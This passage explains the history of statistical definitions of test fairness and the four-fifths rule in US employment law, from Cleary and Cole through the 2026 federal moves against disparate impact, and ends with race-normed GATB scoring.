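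The table also shows that Cleary's condition, oddly, allows a test's scores to correlate more strongly with group membership the worse the test predicts performance. If a test correlates 0.5 with performance, Cleary's condition allows its scores to separate the groups twice as sharply as their performance does, while the no-direct-effect condition allows them to separate the groups only half as sharply. A test that correlates less than 0.2 with performance cannot satisfy Cleary's condition at all, because its scores would need a correlation above 1 with group membership.

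Thorndike's condition always falls between the two, at their geometric mean. Darlington did not expect this to make it popular. He wrote that a compromise may satisfy nobody and that psychometricians do not usually settle definitions that way.

Darlington proposed giving up the search for a purely statistical answer. A college should decide how much it values admitting members of a particular group and express that as a number k. It would then treat a minority applicant with predicted performance Y as equal to a majority applicant with predicted performance Y + k. If k is zero, the college selects on predicted performance alone. Darlington called the result "cultural optimality" and thought the choice of k was a matter of policy.

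### Cole's equal opportunity model

*The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four rival models to readers without statistical training, and described Cleary's, then seven years old, as the traditional one. The newest was by Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, which ran a rival to the SAT. A college cannot admit every applicant who would succeed, because it has too few places and cannot identify them all in advance. In *Bias in Selection*, Cole argued that these applicants should have the same chance of getting in whichever group they belong to, and called this the "equal opportunity model". Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same metric again in 2016, and it is now called equal opportunity.

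Cole compared the models using several invented cases. In Case B, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores and later performance follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.5 in each group. The minority group's average is one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower in later performance. If success means reaching the majority group's average performance, about 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. The regression line for predicting performance from test scores is the same in both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

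The table shows the share of each group that each model admits, then how many it admits of the 31 minority and 200 majority applicants who would succeed.

| Model | Minority admitted | Majority admitted | Of 31 who would succeed | Of 200 who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (Cleary) and employer's (Einhorn and Bass) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 3 | 73 |
| Thorndike's | 13.3% | 21.6% | 8 | 67 |
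| Equal opportunity (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% | 10 | 65 |
| Darlington's, with k = 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 12 | 63 |

The regression model selects the 100 people with the highest predicted performance. Because the regression lines are identical for both groups, everyone faces the same cutoff, 0.71 standard deviations above the majority group's average score. The employer's model gives the same result here because the scatter around the line is also the same in both groups. Everyone admitted has at least a 66% chance of success. But applicants who would succeed have about a 10% chance of admission if they are in the minority group and more than a 36% chance if they are in the majority group.

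Thorndike's model sets the two selection rates in the ratio 31 to 50. The equal opportunity model lowers the minority cutoff to just below the majority average and raises the majority cutoff to 0.81, so that an applicant who would succeed has a 32% chance of admission in either group. In Darlington's model, a bonus of half a standard deviation in predicted performance equals a full standard deviation on this test. The bonus exactly cancels the score gap, so 20% of applicants in each group are admitted.

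In each version, 74 to 76 of the 100 people admitted would succeed, so the difference to the college is small, as Cole points out. But the number of successful minority students ranges from 3 to 12.

However, the equal opportunity model can discriminate unfairly against individuals by Guion's definition. For example, the college rejects a majority applicant who scores 0.5 and has a 61% chance of success, but admits a minority applicant who scores 0 and has a 50% chance. The model also fails predictive parity, because about 78% of the admitted majority students succeed, compared with 61% of the admitted minority students. Under the regression model, the two figures are nearly equal, at about 76% and 74%.

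Cole stated whose interests each model serves. The regression and employer's models suit the selecting institution, which wants as few failures as possible. Thorndike's model is closer to the applicant's point of view, and the equal opportunity model refines it to protect applicants who could succeed. Quotas and Darlington's model serve the social aim of admitting more people from a particular group. Because failure is also harmful, Cole worried that institutions using them could overlook whether those people would succeed.

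Cole's argument for putting the applicant first was strongest where the test works badly for one group. In Case C, the groups have the same average scores and the same success rates, but the test predicts minority performance less well. The regression model then admits very few minority applicants, because even a high score raises their predicted performance only slightly above the average. Cole thought it wrong that applicants should suffer for the institution's failure to find a good predictor. The equal opportunity model admits a larger share of the minority group than of the majority, so the institution is the one that gains from finding a better test. The overall success rate falls from 88% under the employer's model to 81%. In Case D, 15.9% of the minority group could succeed. The regression model admits none of them, while the equal opportunity model requires the college to admit 17%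 of the group.

But the models sometimes agree. In Case A, the two groups would succeed at the same rate, although the minority group scores a standard deviation lower on the test. The regression, employer's, Thorndike and equal opportunity models all admit 20% of each group. (With Darlington's bonus added, the shares are 46% of the minority group and 13.6% of the majority.) Supporters of these models could therefore hold different views of fairness without noticing if they studied only groups like those in Case A, but the studies Cole reviewed seldom found such groups.

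### The last definitions and their modern counterparts

In the same year as Cole's article, Robert Linn described the rule now known as predictive parity. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick combined Cole's rule with an equal chance of rejection for people who would fail. Together, these two requirements give equalized odds. Petersen and Novick also combined Linn's rule with a matching rule for the people rejected.

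Petersen and Novick recommended neither pair because they thought both needed unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell find a flaw in this reasoning, which assumed that equalized odds required equal success rates in the two groups. Case B shows that equal success rates aren't necessary. Its success rates are 31% and 50%, but the equal opportunity cutoffs admit about 9% of the people who would fail in each group, so they come very close to equalized odds.

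Hutchinson and Mitchell match most of the definitions to modern ones. Two general terms help explain the matches. Sufficiency means that people with the same score, or the same decision, have the same chance of success regardless of group. Calibration within groups is one form of sufficiency. Separation means that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores or decisions regardless of group. For yes-or-no decisions, separation is the same as equalized odds.

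| Definition | What has to be equal across groups | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | Chance of being hired, for people equally likely to succeed | A special case of individual fairness |
| Cleary, 1966 | Average outcome at each score | Sufficiency, if distributions are normal |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Ratio of people selected to people who would succeed | None |
| Einhorn and Bass, 1971 | Chance of success at the cutoff | Sufficiency, at the cutoff only |
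| Darlington's no direct effect, 1971 | Scores of people who perform equally well | Separation, if distributions are normal |
| Darlington's zero correlation, 1971 | Average score | Demographic parity, if distributions are normal |
| Cole, 1973 | Selection rate among people who would succeed | Equal opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Success rate among people selected | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Selection rate among people who would succeed, and rejection rate among people who would fail | Equalized odds (separation) |
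| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Success rate among people selected, and failure rate among people rejected | Sufficiency, applied to decisions |

Correlations and regression lines describe only part of how two quantities relate. Two groups can have the same average score while one has far more people at both extremes, and a high cutoff would then select more people from that group. If all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, zero correlation implies independence, so Darlington's older condition is as strong as the modern one. But membership in one of two groups takes only two values, so it can't follow a normal distribution. For the disputes that produced these formulas, Darlington's conditions therefore match the modern ones only approximately.

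Several of these researchers did not endorse the criteria they defined. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Darlington, Linn, and Petersen and Novick were exploring the possibilities. Linn introduced predictive parity without recommending it, so it is hard to infer his moral views from the formula. But Cole recommended her criterion for wide use in colleges and employment.

### Hunter and Schmidt's three ethical positions

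In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that the choice between conflicting definitions of fairness reflected ethical positions people already held, and they described three of these positions.

An unqualified individualist wants the institution to select the people with the highest predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race if it helps. A qualified individualist also wants to select by predicted performance but refuses to use race or sex, however much they would improve the prediction. A supporter of quotas believes each group is entitled to a share of the places.

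Cleary's definition fits unqualified individualism. If the regression lines differ, removing the bias means giving each group its own line, and so using race as a predictor. Where the lines coincide, as in Case B, race adds nothing to the prediction, and the two kinds of individualist select the same people. In Case A, an unqualified individualist would use separate lines and admit 20% of each group. A qualified individualist would refuse to consider race, which would leave the test's error uncorrected. Applying one cutoff to everyone would admit 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority, although the two groups are equally likely to succeed.

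Hunter and Schmidt classed Thorndike's rule as a form of quota, with shares based on success rates instead of population. By the same reasoning, Cole's model is also a quota, because it too gives the groups different cutoffs when their predicted performance is the same. She would probably have disagreed, because the model makes guarantees only to group members who could succeed, not to the group as a whole. And in some of the reversed cases she tried, where the minority group had the majority's figures, the regression model was unfair to the majority by her standard.

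They also criticized the causal reasoning behind Darlington's no-direct-effect condition. Ability may influence a test score, but researchers do not observe ability. They use a substitute, such as a college grade average from four years after the test, which can't have caused the earlier score.

They concluded that no purely statistical approach could settle what counts as fair use of a test. The three positions are incompatible, and someone who holds one won't give it up because another's formula has better mathematical properties. But a single calculation can serve more than one position. A qualified individualist and an unqualified one can both check whether regression lines differ, then disagree about how to respond to a difference.

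### Expected utility and the end of the work

In response to the conflict, Petersen and Novick proposed dropping the idea of equality between groups and selecting applicants to maximize expected utility. The institution would assign a value to each possible result, such as admitting someone who succeeds or rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and then choose the cutoffs with the highest expected total. If it thought reducing disadvantage had a high social value, it could assign a higher value to a disadvantaged applicant's success.

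A college can also run the method backwards to find what values would justify a given set of cutoffs. Suppose the college in Case B gives a value of 1 to a majority student who succeeds and 0 to anyone who fails. Valuing a minority student's success at 1 would then reproduce the regression model's choices. Reproducing the choices of Thorndike's model would take a value of about 1.3, Cole's about 1.4, and Darlington's about 1.5. In Case A, though, Cole's model corresponds to a value of 1, so the size of the preference her rule implies for minority applicants depends on the test and the groups. A college that adopted the rule would not know the size of that preference until it did the calculation.

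One drawback of utility theory was that an institution would have had to write down how much more it valued one student's success than another's. Thorndike's and Cole's rules let it favor a group to some degree without naming a figure. Utility theory also didn't help in choosing that figure. A college could use it to act on values it already had, but the public disagreement was about the values themselves.

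The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped after that issue. They blame the number of competing definitions, with little guidance on when to prefer one over another, and a growing distance between the research and the practical needs of politics and the law. In *The Many Definitions of Test Bias*, Flaugher (1977) observed that research on selection models was "leading us to examine our own value systems", a task for which statisticians had no special training.

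Many researchers moved to a narrower problem, bias in individual test questions. Under the method now called differential item functioning, a question is suspect if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A test company can run this check without waiting for college grades or deciding who deserves a place. But the usual measure of ability is the person's total score on the same test. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) points out that the method therefore cannot detect a bias that affects the whole test.

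Cole became an executive at ETS. In her paper for the Commission, she no longer proposed a formula. She wrote that fairness "cannot be represented by a single number from a single approach". In 2001, she and a colleague wrote that the research results had been disappointing. Nobody had found a statistic that could show unambiguously whether a test was fair, and the profession's views of fairness often conflicted with the public's.

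Cleary's definition outlasted its rivals. Most testing experts preferred it, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, and *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary* (Meade and Tonidandel, 2015) describes it as a codified, central approach to evaluating tests, though one with numerous shortcomings. Unlike its rivals, it let a test company defend a test without taking a position on who should be admitted, and it left the institution free to select whoever it predicted would do best. Its survival therefore does not show that it was the most neutral definition. Outside the profession, people kept judging tests by the gap in average scores between groups, a definition that the Commission called frequently used but unacceptable.

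## The four-fifths rule in hiring, 1971 to 2026

While testing experts argued over how to define bias, government officials needed a quick way to decide which employers' tests to investigate, so they compared selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure is considered suspect if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Officials meant the rule for choosing cases to investigate, but computer scientists later turned it into a definition of bias. Fairness software now applies it to mortgages and medical data as well as jobs.

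### Griggs and the California committee

The electricity company Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements excluded Black people at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. It reasoned that Congress aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep such a requirement only by showing that it was related to the job.

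The lower courts' finding was generous to the company. Even *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel criticizes the ruling, points out that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

*Griggs* created liability for disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face and lacks adequate justification. (Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.) But the Court gave no figure for how large a gap between groups would require an employer to justify its rule.

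Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% figure to Californian guidance from 1972, but could not find an official explanation for it. An account of the drafting committee's meeting, which they treat as anecdotal, describes two compromises. Some members wanted a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one, so the committee agreed that nobody would need to run the test if an employer met a percentage threshold. Some members wanted that threshold to be 70% and others wanted 90%, so the committee chose 80%.

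Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a procedure that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. Dividing 67 by 90 gives 0.74, so the procedure fails the four-fifths rule. It would have passed under the 70% threshold that some committee members favored. It would have to select 72% of Black applicants to pass at 80%, and 81% to pass at 90%. Arithmetic alone can't determine which threshold is right. A higher threshold catches more discrimination but also forces more innocent employers to defend themselves, and the committee members evidently weighed those two effects differently.

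### The Uniform Guidelines

The rule reached the federal government by 1974, when the office that supervised federal contractors began using it to trigger further scrutiny. In 1978 four agencies adopted it in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and, by one estimate at the time, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

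Under the Guidelines, the agencies would treat a procedure with an "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact, as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it. An employer could validate a test by showing that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. Validation was technical and expensive, and an employer whose procedure had no adverse impact did not have to do it. Near the 80% threshold, a few more or fewer hires could therefore determine whether an employer had to validate its procedure.

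Under the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. In official questions and answers, they called the figure a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition". A smaller gap can still count under the Guidelines if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if there are few applicants. Agencies can also consider whether the employer's own conduct changed who applied.

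That last exception covers cases where recruiting more minority applicants lowers their selection rate, even though more of them are hired. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 white applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants. The rates are 50% and 44%, a ratio of 0.88. The employer then recruits in Black neighborhoods, gets 100 Black applicants and hires 35 of them, while still hiring half of the white applicants. It has hired 13 more Black applicants than before, but the ratio has fallen to 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

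The exception for small numbers is just as necessary. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms where half the applicants are women. Each hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 200 applicants and hires 30 men and 20 women. The other has 20 applicants and hires three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for discriminating against men.

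Fisher's exact test, a significance test that courts often use, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if sex had no bearing on who got hired. The table adds two larger firms for comparison.

| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) | 0.67 | Fails | 100% |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) | 0.67 | Fails | About 14% |
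| 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 0.67 | Fails | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 2,800 (28%) | 0.93 | Passes | About 0.2% |

The small firm could not have passed the four-fifths rule, because it made five hires from equal numbers of men and women, and the most even split possible was three to two. Raghavan and Kim are right that the gap means more at the firm with 200 applicants, but even there it would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% cutoff. At the firm with 20,000 applicants, a gap of two percentage points easily passes the four-fifths rule but is very unlikely to be due to chance.

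Significance tests have the opposite weakness to the ratio, since with enough applicants they will detect gaps too small to matter. A 2013 article on the enforcement of these laws, by the psychologists Rick Jacobs, Kevin Murphy and Jay Silva, is subtitled *Being Big is Worse than Being Bad*.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a procedure that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75, although the two rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejects 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of white applicants.

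### What the ratio proves in court

Courts have been wary of the rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that it had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Federal appeals courts have mostly agreed, according to Raghavan and Kim. A ratio below 0.8 can be enough to start a case, but often isn't when there are few applicants. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 is not protected if the gap in selection rates is statistically significant.

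Even a worker who convinces a court that the gap is real has not yet won. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, partly to reverse a Supreme Court decision from 1989 that had made it easier for employers to justify their practices. A case that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

1. The worker must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
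3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

The four-fifths ratio is relevant only to the worker's opening case, in which the worker must also identify the practice responsible for the disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were not white and that most of the company's other employees were. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough, because the workers had not connected the difference to a specific hiring practice.

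Someone must also decide which population to use for comparison. In Watkins and Chen's example, a lawyer could compare the share of women among the firefighters who serve Brooklyn with the share of women in Brooklyn, or in all of New York City, where the fire department recruits. Courts make this choice based on the facts of each case and the history of the statute, and some claims have failed because the workers chose too broad a population.

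The ratio does not measure whether the test is useful or whether a better one exists. An employer can fail the four-fifths rule and still act lawfully if the test is valid and no equally good alternative would reduce the gap in selection rates. Raghavan and Kim note that very few workers have won by pointing to an alternative, so in practice most of these cases depend on the gap and the employer's justification for it.

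### From rule of thumb to definition

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which gave machine-learning researchers a formula for the legal term. If A is the majority group and B the minority, a set of decisions has disparate impact when

P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) ≤ 0.8

The formula is a looser version of demographic parity, which would require this ratio to equal 1. Watkins and Chen quote the formula in full and describe how much had changed since 1978.

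| | Uniform Guidelines | Feldman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Status of a low ratio | Evidence that agencies generally accept | Definition of disparate impact |
| Decisions covered | Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Groups | Each race, sex and ethnic group | Any two groups |
| Standard of comparison | The group with the highest rate | The majority group |
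| Exceptions | Small numbers, significance, changes in who applies | None |

Some of these changes alter the result. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 500 white applicants, 120 of 200 Asian applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. Under the Guidelines, the Black selection rate of 40% is two-thirds of the highest rate, 60%, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. A programmer who needs two groups might combine the Asian and Black applicants. Their combined selection rate is 160 of 300, or 53%, which is 89% of the white rate, so the employer passes.

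Making the majority the standard of comparison excludes adverse impact on the majority. If an employer selects 50% of the majority and 70% of a minority, the majority's rate is only 71% of the minority's, which the Guidelines count as evidence of adverse impact. The 2015 formula divides the minority's rate by the majority's, giving 1.4, which does not count as disparate impact.

Watkins and Chen object mainly to the metric's name. Researchers may define a technical term however they like, and a formula for machine learning has to leave out most of what a court would consider. But someone who runs a program that reports "disparate impact" will reasonably think they have learned something about their legal position, when they have only divided one rate by another. Watkins and Chen therefore ask their colleagues to stop using the term for the metric.

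Fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate metrics for developers, spread the confusion. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, described a ratio of 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". IBM's AI Fairness 360 used the 80% threshold in a tutorial on medical spending. A commercial mortgage monitor from Fairplay AI used it too, although the rule does not appear in the federal regulations on fair lending.

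Aequitas, another toolkit, also applied the threshold to other metrics, including false positive rates. A group passed if its rate was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. By that standard, false positive rates of 40% and 33% are acceptable, but rates of 1% and 1.3% are not. The California committee had chosen its figure as a compromise for selection rates, so it gives no basis for deciding how far error rates may differ.

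Watkins and Chen reported at least 600,000 downloads of these toolkits by February 2022. More than half were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which didn't call its ratio "disparate impact" or suggest a threshold, so the total overstates the problem. But people who have to decide whether a model is acceptable want a number, and Watkins and Chen also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and borrowed the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

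### Building a model to pass

The agencies calculated the ratio after an employer had made its decisions, but developers often calculate it before a model has made any, and adjust the model until the ratio is high enough. Raghavan and Kim think this practice is a bigger problem than the crudeness of the threshold.

The ratio depends only on who gets selected and which group they belong to. The lender in the loan example approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. It could reach 0.8 by approving 48 people in group B, though only 30 of them would repay. It could also cut approvals in group A from 60 to 37, which would help nobody in group B. Or it could choose borrowers from both groups by lottery, since purely random predictions pass every test that compares selection rates.

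Automatic methods search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. If the most accurate model overall has a lower ratio, the search will usually end very close to 0.8, because raising the ratio further would reduce accuracy. The developer then builds in about as much inequality as the rule tolerates, although officials allowed that tolerance so that they could ignore minor cases.

Companies that sell hiring software tend to do this by hand. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the data that contribute most to any gap, and repeat until the model passes. This may remove a real barrier, such as a preference for graduates of certain colleges. It is also a good way to avoid lawsuits. A worker who cannot show a gap in selection rates cannot get past the first stage of a disparate impact case, so the employer never has to prove that its test is related to the job.

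A developer also has considerable freedom over how to measure the ratio. A model that passes the four-fifths rule when tested on applicants in New York may fail it when tested on applicants in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A company worried about its results could add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data, which would raise the group's selection rate without changing the model. Sometimes it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. If a program searches a platform for the ten people who best match a vacancy, the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only those with the right qualifications.

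The ratio is also hard to apply to scores because it requires a yes-or-no decision. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above an employer's cutoff, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer then interviews people in order of score until it has filled ten jobs, and the 20 highest scores all belong to men, it may never interview a woman.

### Reasons to keep a simple ratio

Raghavan and Kim do not want to abolish comparisons of selection rates. The ratio does not take outcomes into account, which is also its main advantage. Metrics such as equal opportunity and predictive parity rely on a record of who succeeded, and that record may be biased, as college grades may have been in Cleary's study. If an employer's managers underrate women, a model can predict their ratings equally accurately for both sexes and still select few women, and only the selection rates would reveal a problem.

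Outsiders can also calculate selection rates from a list of applicants and decisions, without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. The risk of a ratio below four-fifths gives companies a reason to look for alternatives. Researchers have found that several models can be about equally accurate on the same task while differing widely in their selection rates, so a company that looks may be able to reduce the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

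Using the ratio this way rests on a fairly modest moral assumption, that the employer should have to explain why groups fare very differently. Someone who believes that groups often differ in their qualifications can accept this as long as the explanation is not too hard to give. The assumption is much weaker than the view that fairness consists of equal selection rates, which the 2015 formula comes close to expressing.

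Raghavan and Kim would add other checks during development, when the developer has data on actual outcomes. For example, the developer could test whether the model's scores are calibrated within groups and whether it predicts equally well for each group.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the four-fifths rule's ratio without its threshold. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group and reports the result as the impact ratio. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which avoids some of the difficulty with cutoffs. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the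 figure might lead to a lawsuit.

### The federal reversal

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC stopped relying on the theory. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional.

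The office argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for effects alone is always at risk, and its safest response is to watch the racial makeup of its hires and adjust. In the office's view, the government is then pushing employers to discriminate by race, which the Constitution forbids. The office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done best. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

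The office concluded that disparate impact law can survive only as a way of detecting practices that probably hide intentional discrimination. It would presume that ordinary requirements are job-related, and hold an employer liable only for those with no plausible connection to the job. Workers would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that an alternative would serve the employer just as well, including on cost. The office also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" items that the Guidelines require an employer to document for a study of whether test scores correlate with performance. The opinion does not discuss the 80% threshold, but under its standard, whether an employer met the threshold would matter far less.

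Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They argued that Title VII has never been only about motive, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They objected that the Justice Department had offered no evidence that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race. They added that disparate impact is one of the few rules that make employers check whether automated hiring tools create unjustified barriers.

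Raghavan and Kim provide some of the missing evidence. They report that companies in the software industry do rebuild their models until the selection rates look right. The companies usually do this by removing a piece of data for every applicant, which is different from preferring a particular applicant because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that distinction, holding that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Someone who disagrees will find the incentive to make such changes much less troubling, and may think the law is meant to create it.

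The office's presumption in favor of ordinary requirements is harder to defend as a reading of existing law. The requirements it lists include aptitude tests and high school graduation, much like the two that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office attributes that decision to suspicious circumstances at Duke Power, such as the date of the new test. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no intent to discriminate and ruled against it because of the requirements' consequences.

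Federal agencies have acted on the opinion in stages. On July 31, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees hiring for the federal civil service, removed the Guidelines from its regulations through an interim rule. OPM kept its requirement that hiring practices be job-related and rest on a sound analysis of the job. Earlier that month, the EEOC had voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) dates that reporting requirement to 1966. The reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so investigators cannot calculate a four-fifths ratio from them, but can use them to decide where to look for one. In October, the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC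 votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review lists this among ten actions in the commission's regulatory agenda. By October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission does not appear to have issued the proposal by early December.

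Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations but would not change Title VII, which still sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case and has never contained a numerical threshold. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts, so workers can still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. Employers have to decide whether to keep checking their selection rates. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes that choice as more complicated since the opinion. An employer that doesn't check may first learn of a gap from a lawsuit. If it finds a gap and changes its test to reduce it, rejected applicants from the majority may cite the change as evidence of discrimination. The employer also cannot keep the test and adjust the scores by race, because Congress banned that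 in the same 1991 act that wrote disparate impact into the statute.

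## Race-normed job tests in the US Employment Service, 1981 to 1991

Some government job offices adjusted applicants' test scores by race for about ten years before Congress banned the practice. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, gives technical help to the state offices that match job seekers with employers. In 1981 it began extending an old test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), to many more occupations. The test measures cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities, and the agency had concluded that it predicted performance in almost every job.

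Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If the offices had sent employers only the highest scorers, they would have sent few Black applicants, and an employer who hired from that list might have faced a disparate impact case. The agency therefore kept using the test but adjusted the scores by race.

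### One raw score, three percentiles

Staff first converted an applicant's test results into a score for the relevant family of jobs. They then looked up that score in a table for the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other", which was mainly white and Asian). The table gave the applicant's percentile among workers from the same group who had taken the test in earlier studies. Agency staff called this within-group scoring, and it became widely known as race-norming.

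In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a 1994 article attacking the practice, the psychologist Linda Gottfredson gives the percentiles for a raw score of 300 in one family of skilled jobs.

| Applicant's group | Raw score | Reported percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 | 79 |
| Hispanic | 300 | 62 |
| Other | 300 | 38 |

The offices referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. Employers saw each applicant's percentile but not their group, and applicants did not know about the adjustment.

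Within-group scoring satisfies demographic parity at any cutoff. If an office refers everyone at or above the 80th percentile of their own group, it refers about a fifth of each group. The rates match only if the applicants resemble the workers whose scores were used to make the percentile tables, and those workers were convenience samples. When reviewers later tried the rule on workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that half of the nonminority workers passed, the median pass rate for minority workers was 55%.

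### The Justice Department's objection

In November 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, told the Employment Service that its scoring was illegal. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of the National Academies review that followed, describes the dispute. Reynolds argued that the Constitution allows racial preferences only as a last resort, to remedy serious and persistent discrimination by a particular employer. The job offices gave preference whether or not the employer had ever discriminated. He also cited a clause in Title VII stating that the law does not require preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance.

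The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law answered that the Supreme Court had let employers adopt race-conscious hiring plans voluntarily. It also said that an appeals court had approved adding 250 points to minority candidates' scores on a promotion exam, after evidence that the exam underpredicted their performance. Other appeals courts had rejected similar schemes. The Employment Service was also in a weaker position than those employers because it was not hiring anyone itself.

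The two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

### What the Academy found

The committee published its report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, in 1989. It estimated that GATB scores had a modest average correlation of 0.3 with job performance, after correcting for errors in measuring performance. At that correlation, someone who scores at the 16th percentile still has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, compared with 62% for someone at the 84th percentile. The committee also found no basis for the Labor Department's claim that wider use of the test would save employers about $80 billion a year.

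The committee compared racial groups using 72 studies that each included at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority workers. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* reports an average uncorrected correlation between test scores and job performance of 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. A single prediction line for both groups did not generally underpredict Black workers' performance and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it. The test was therefore not biased against them by Cleary's definition.

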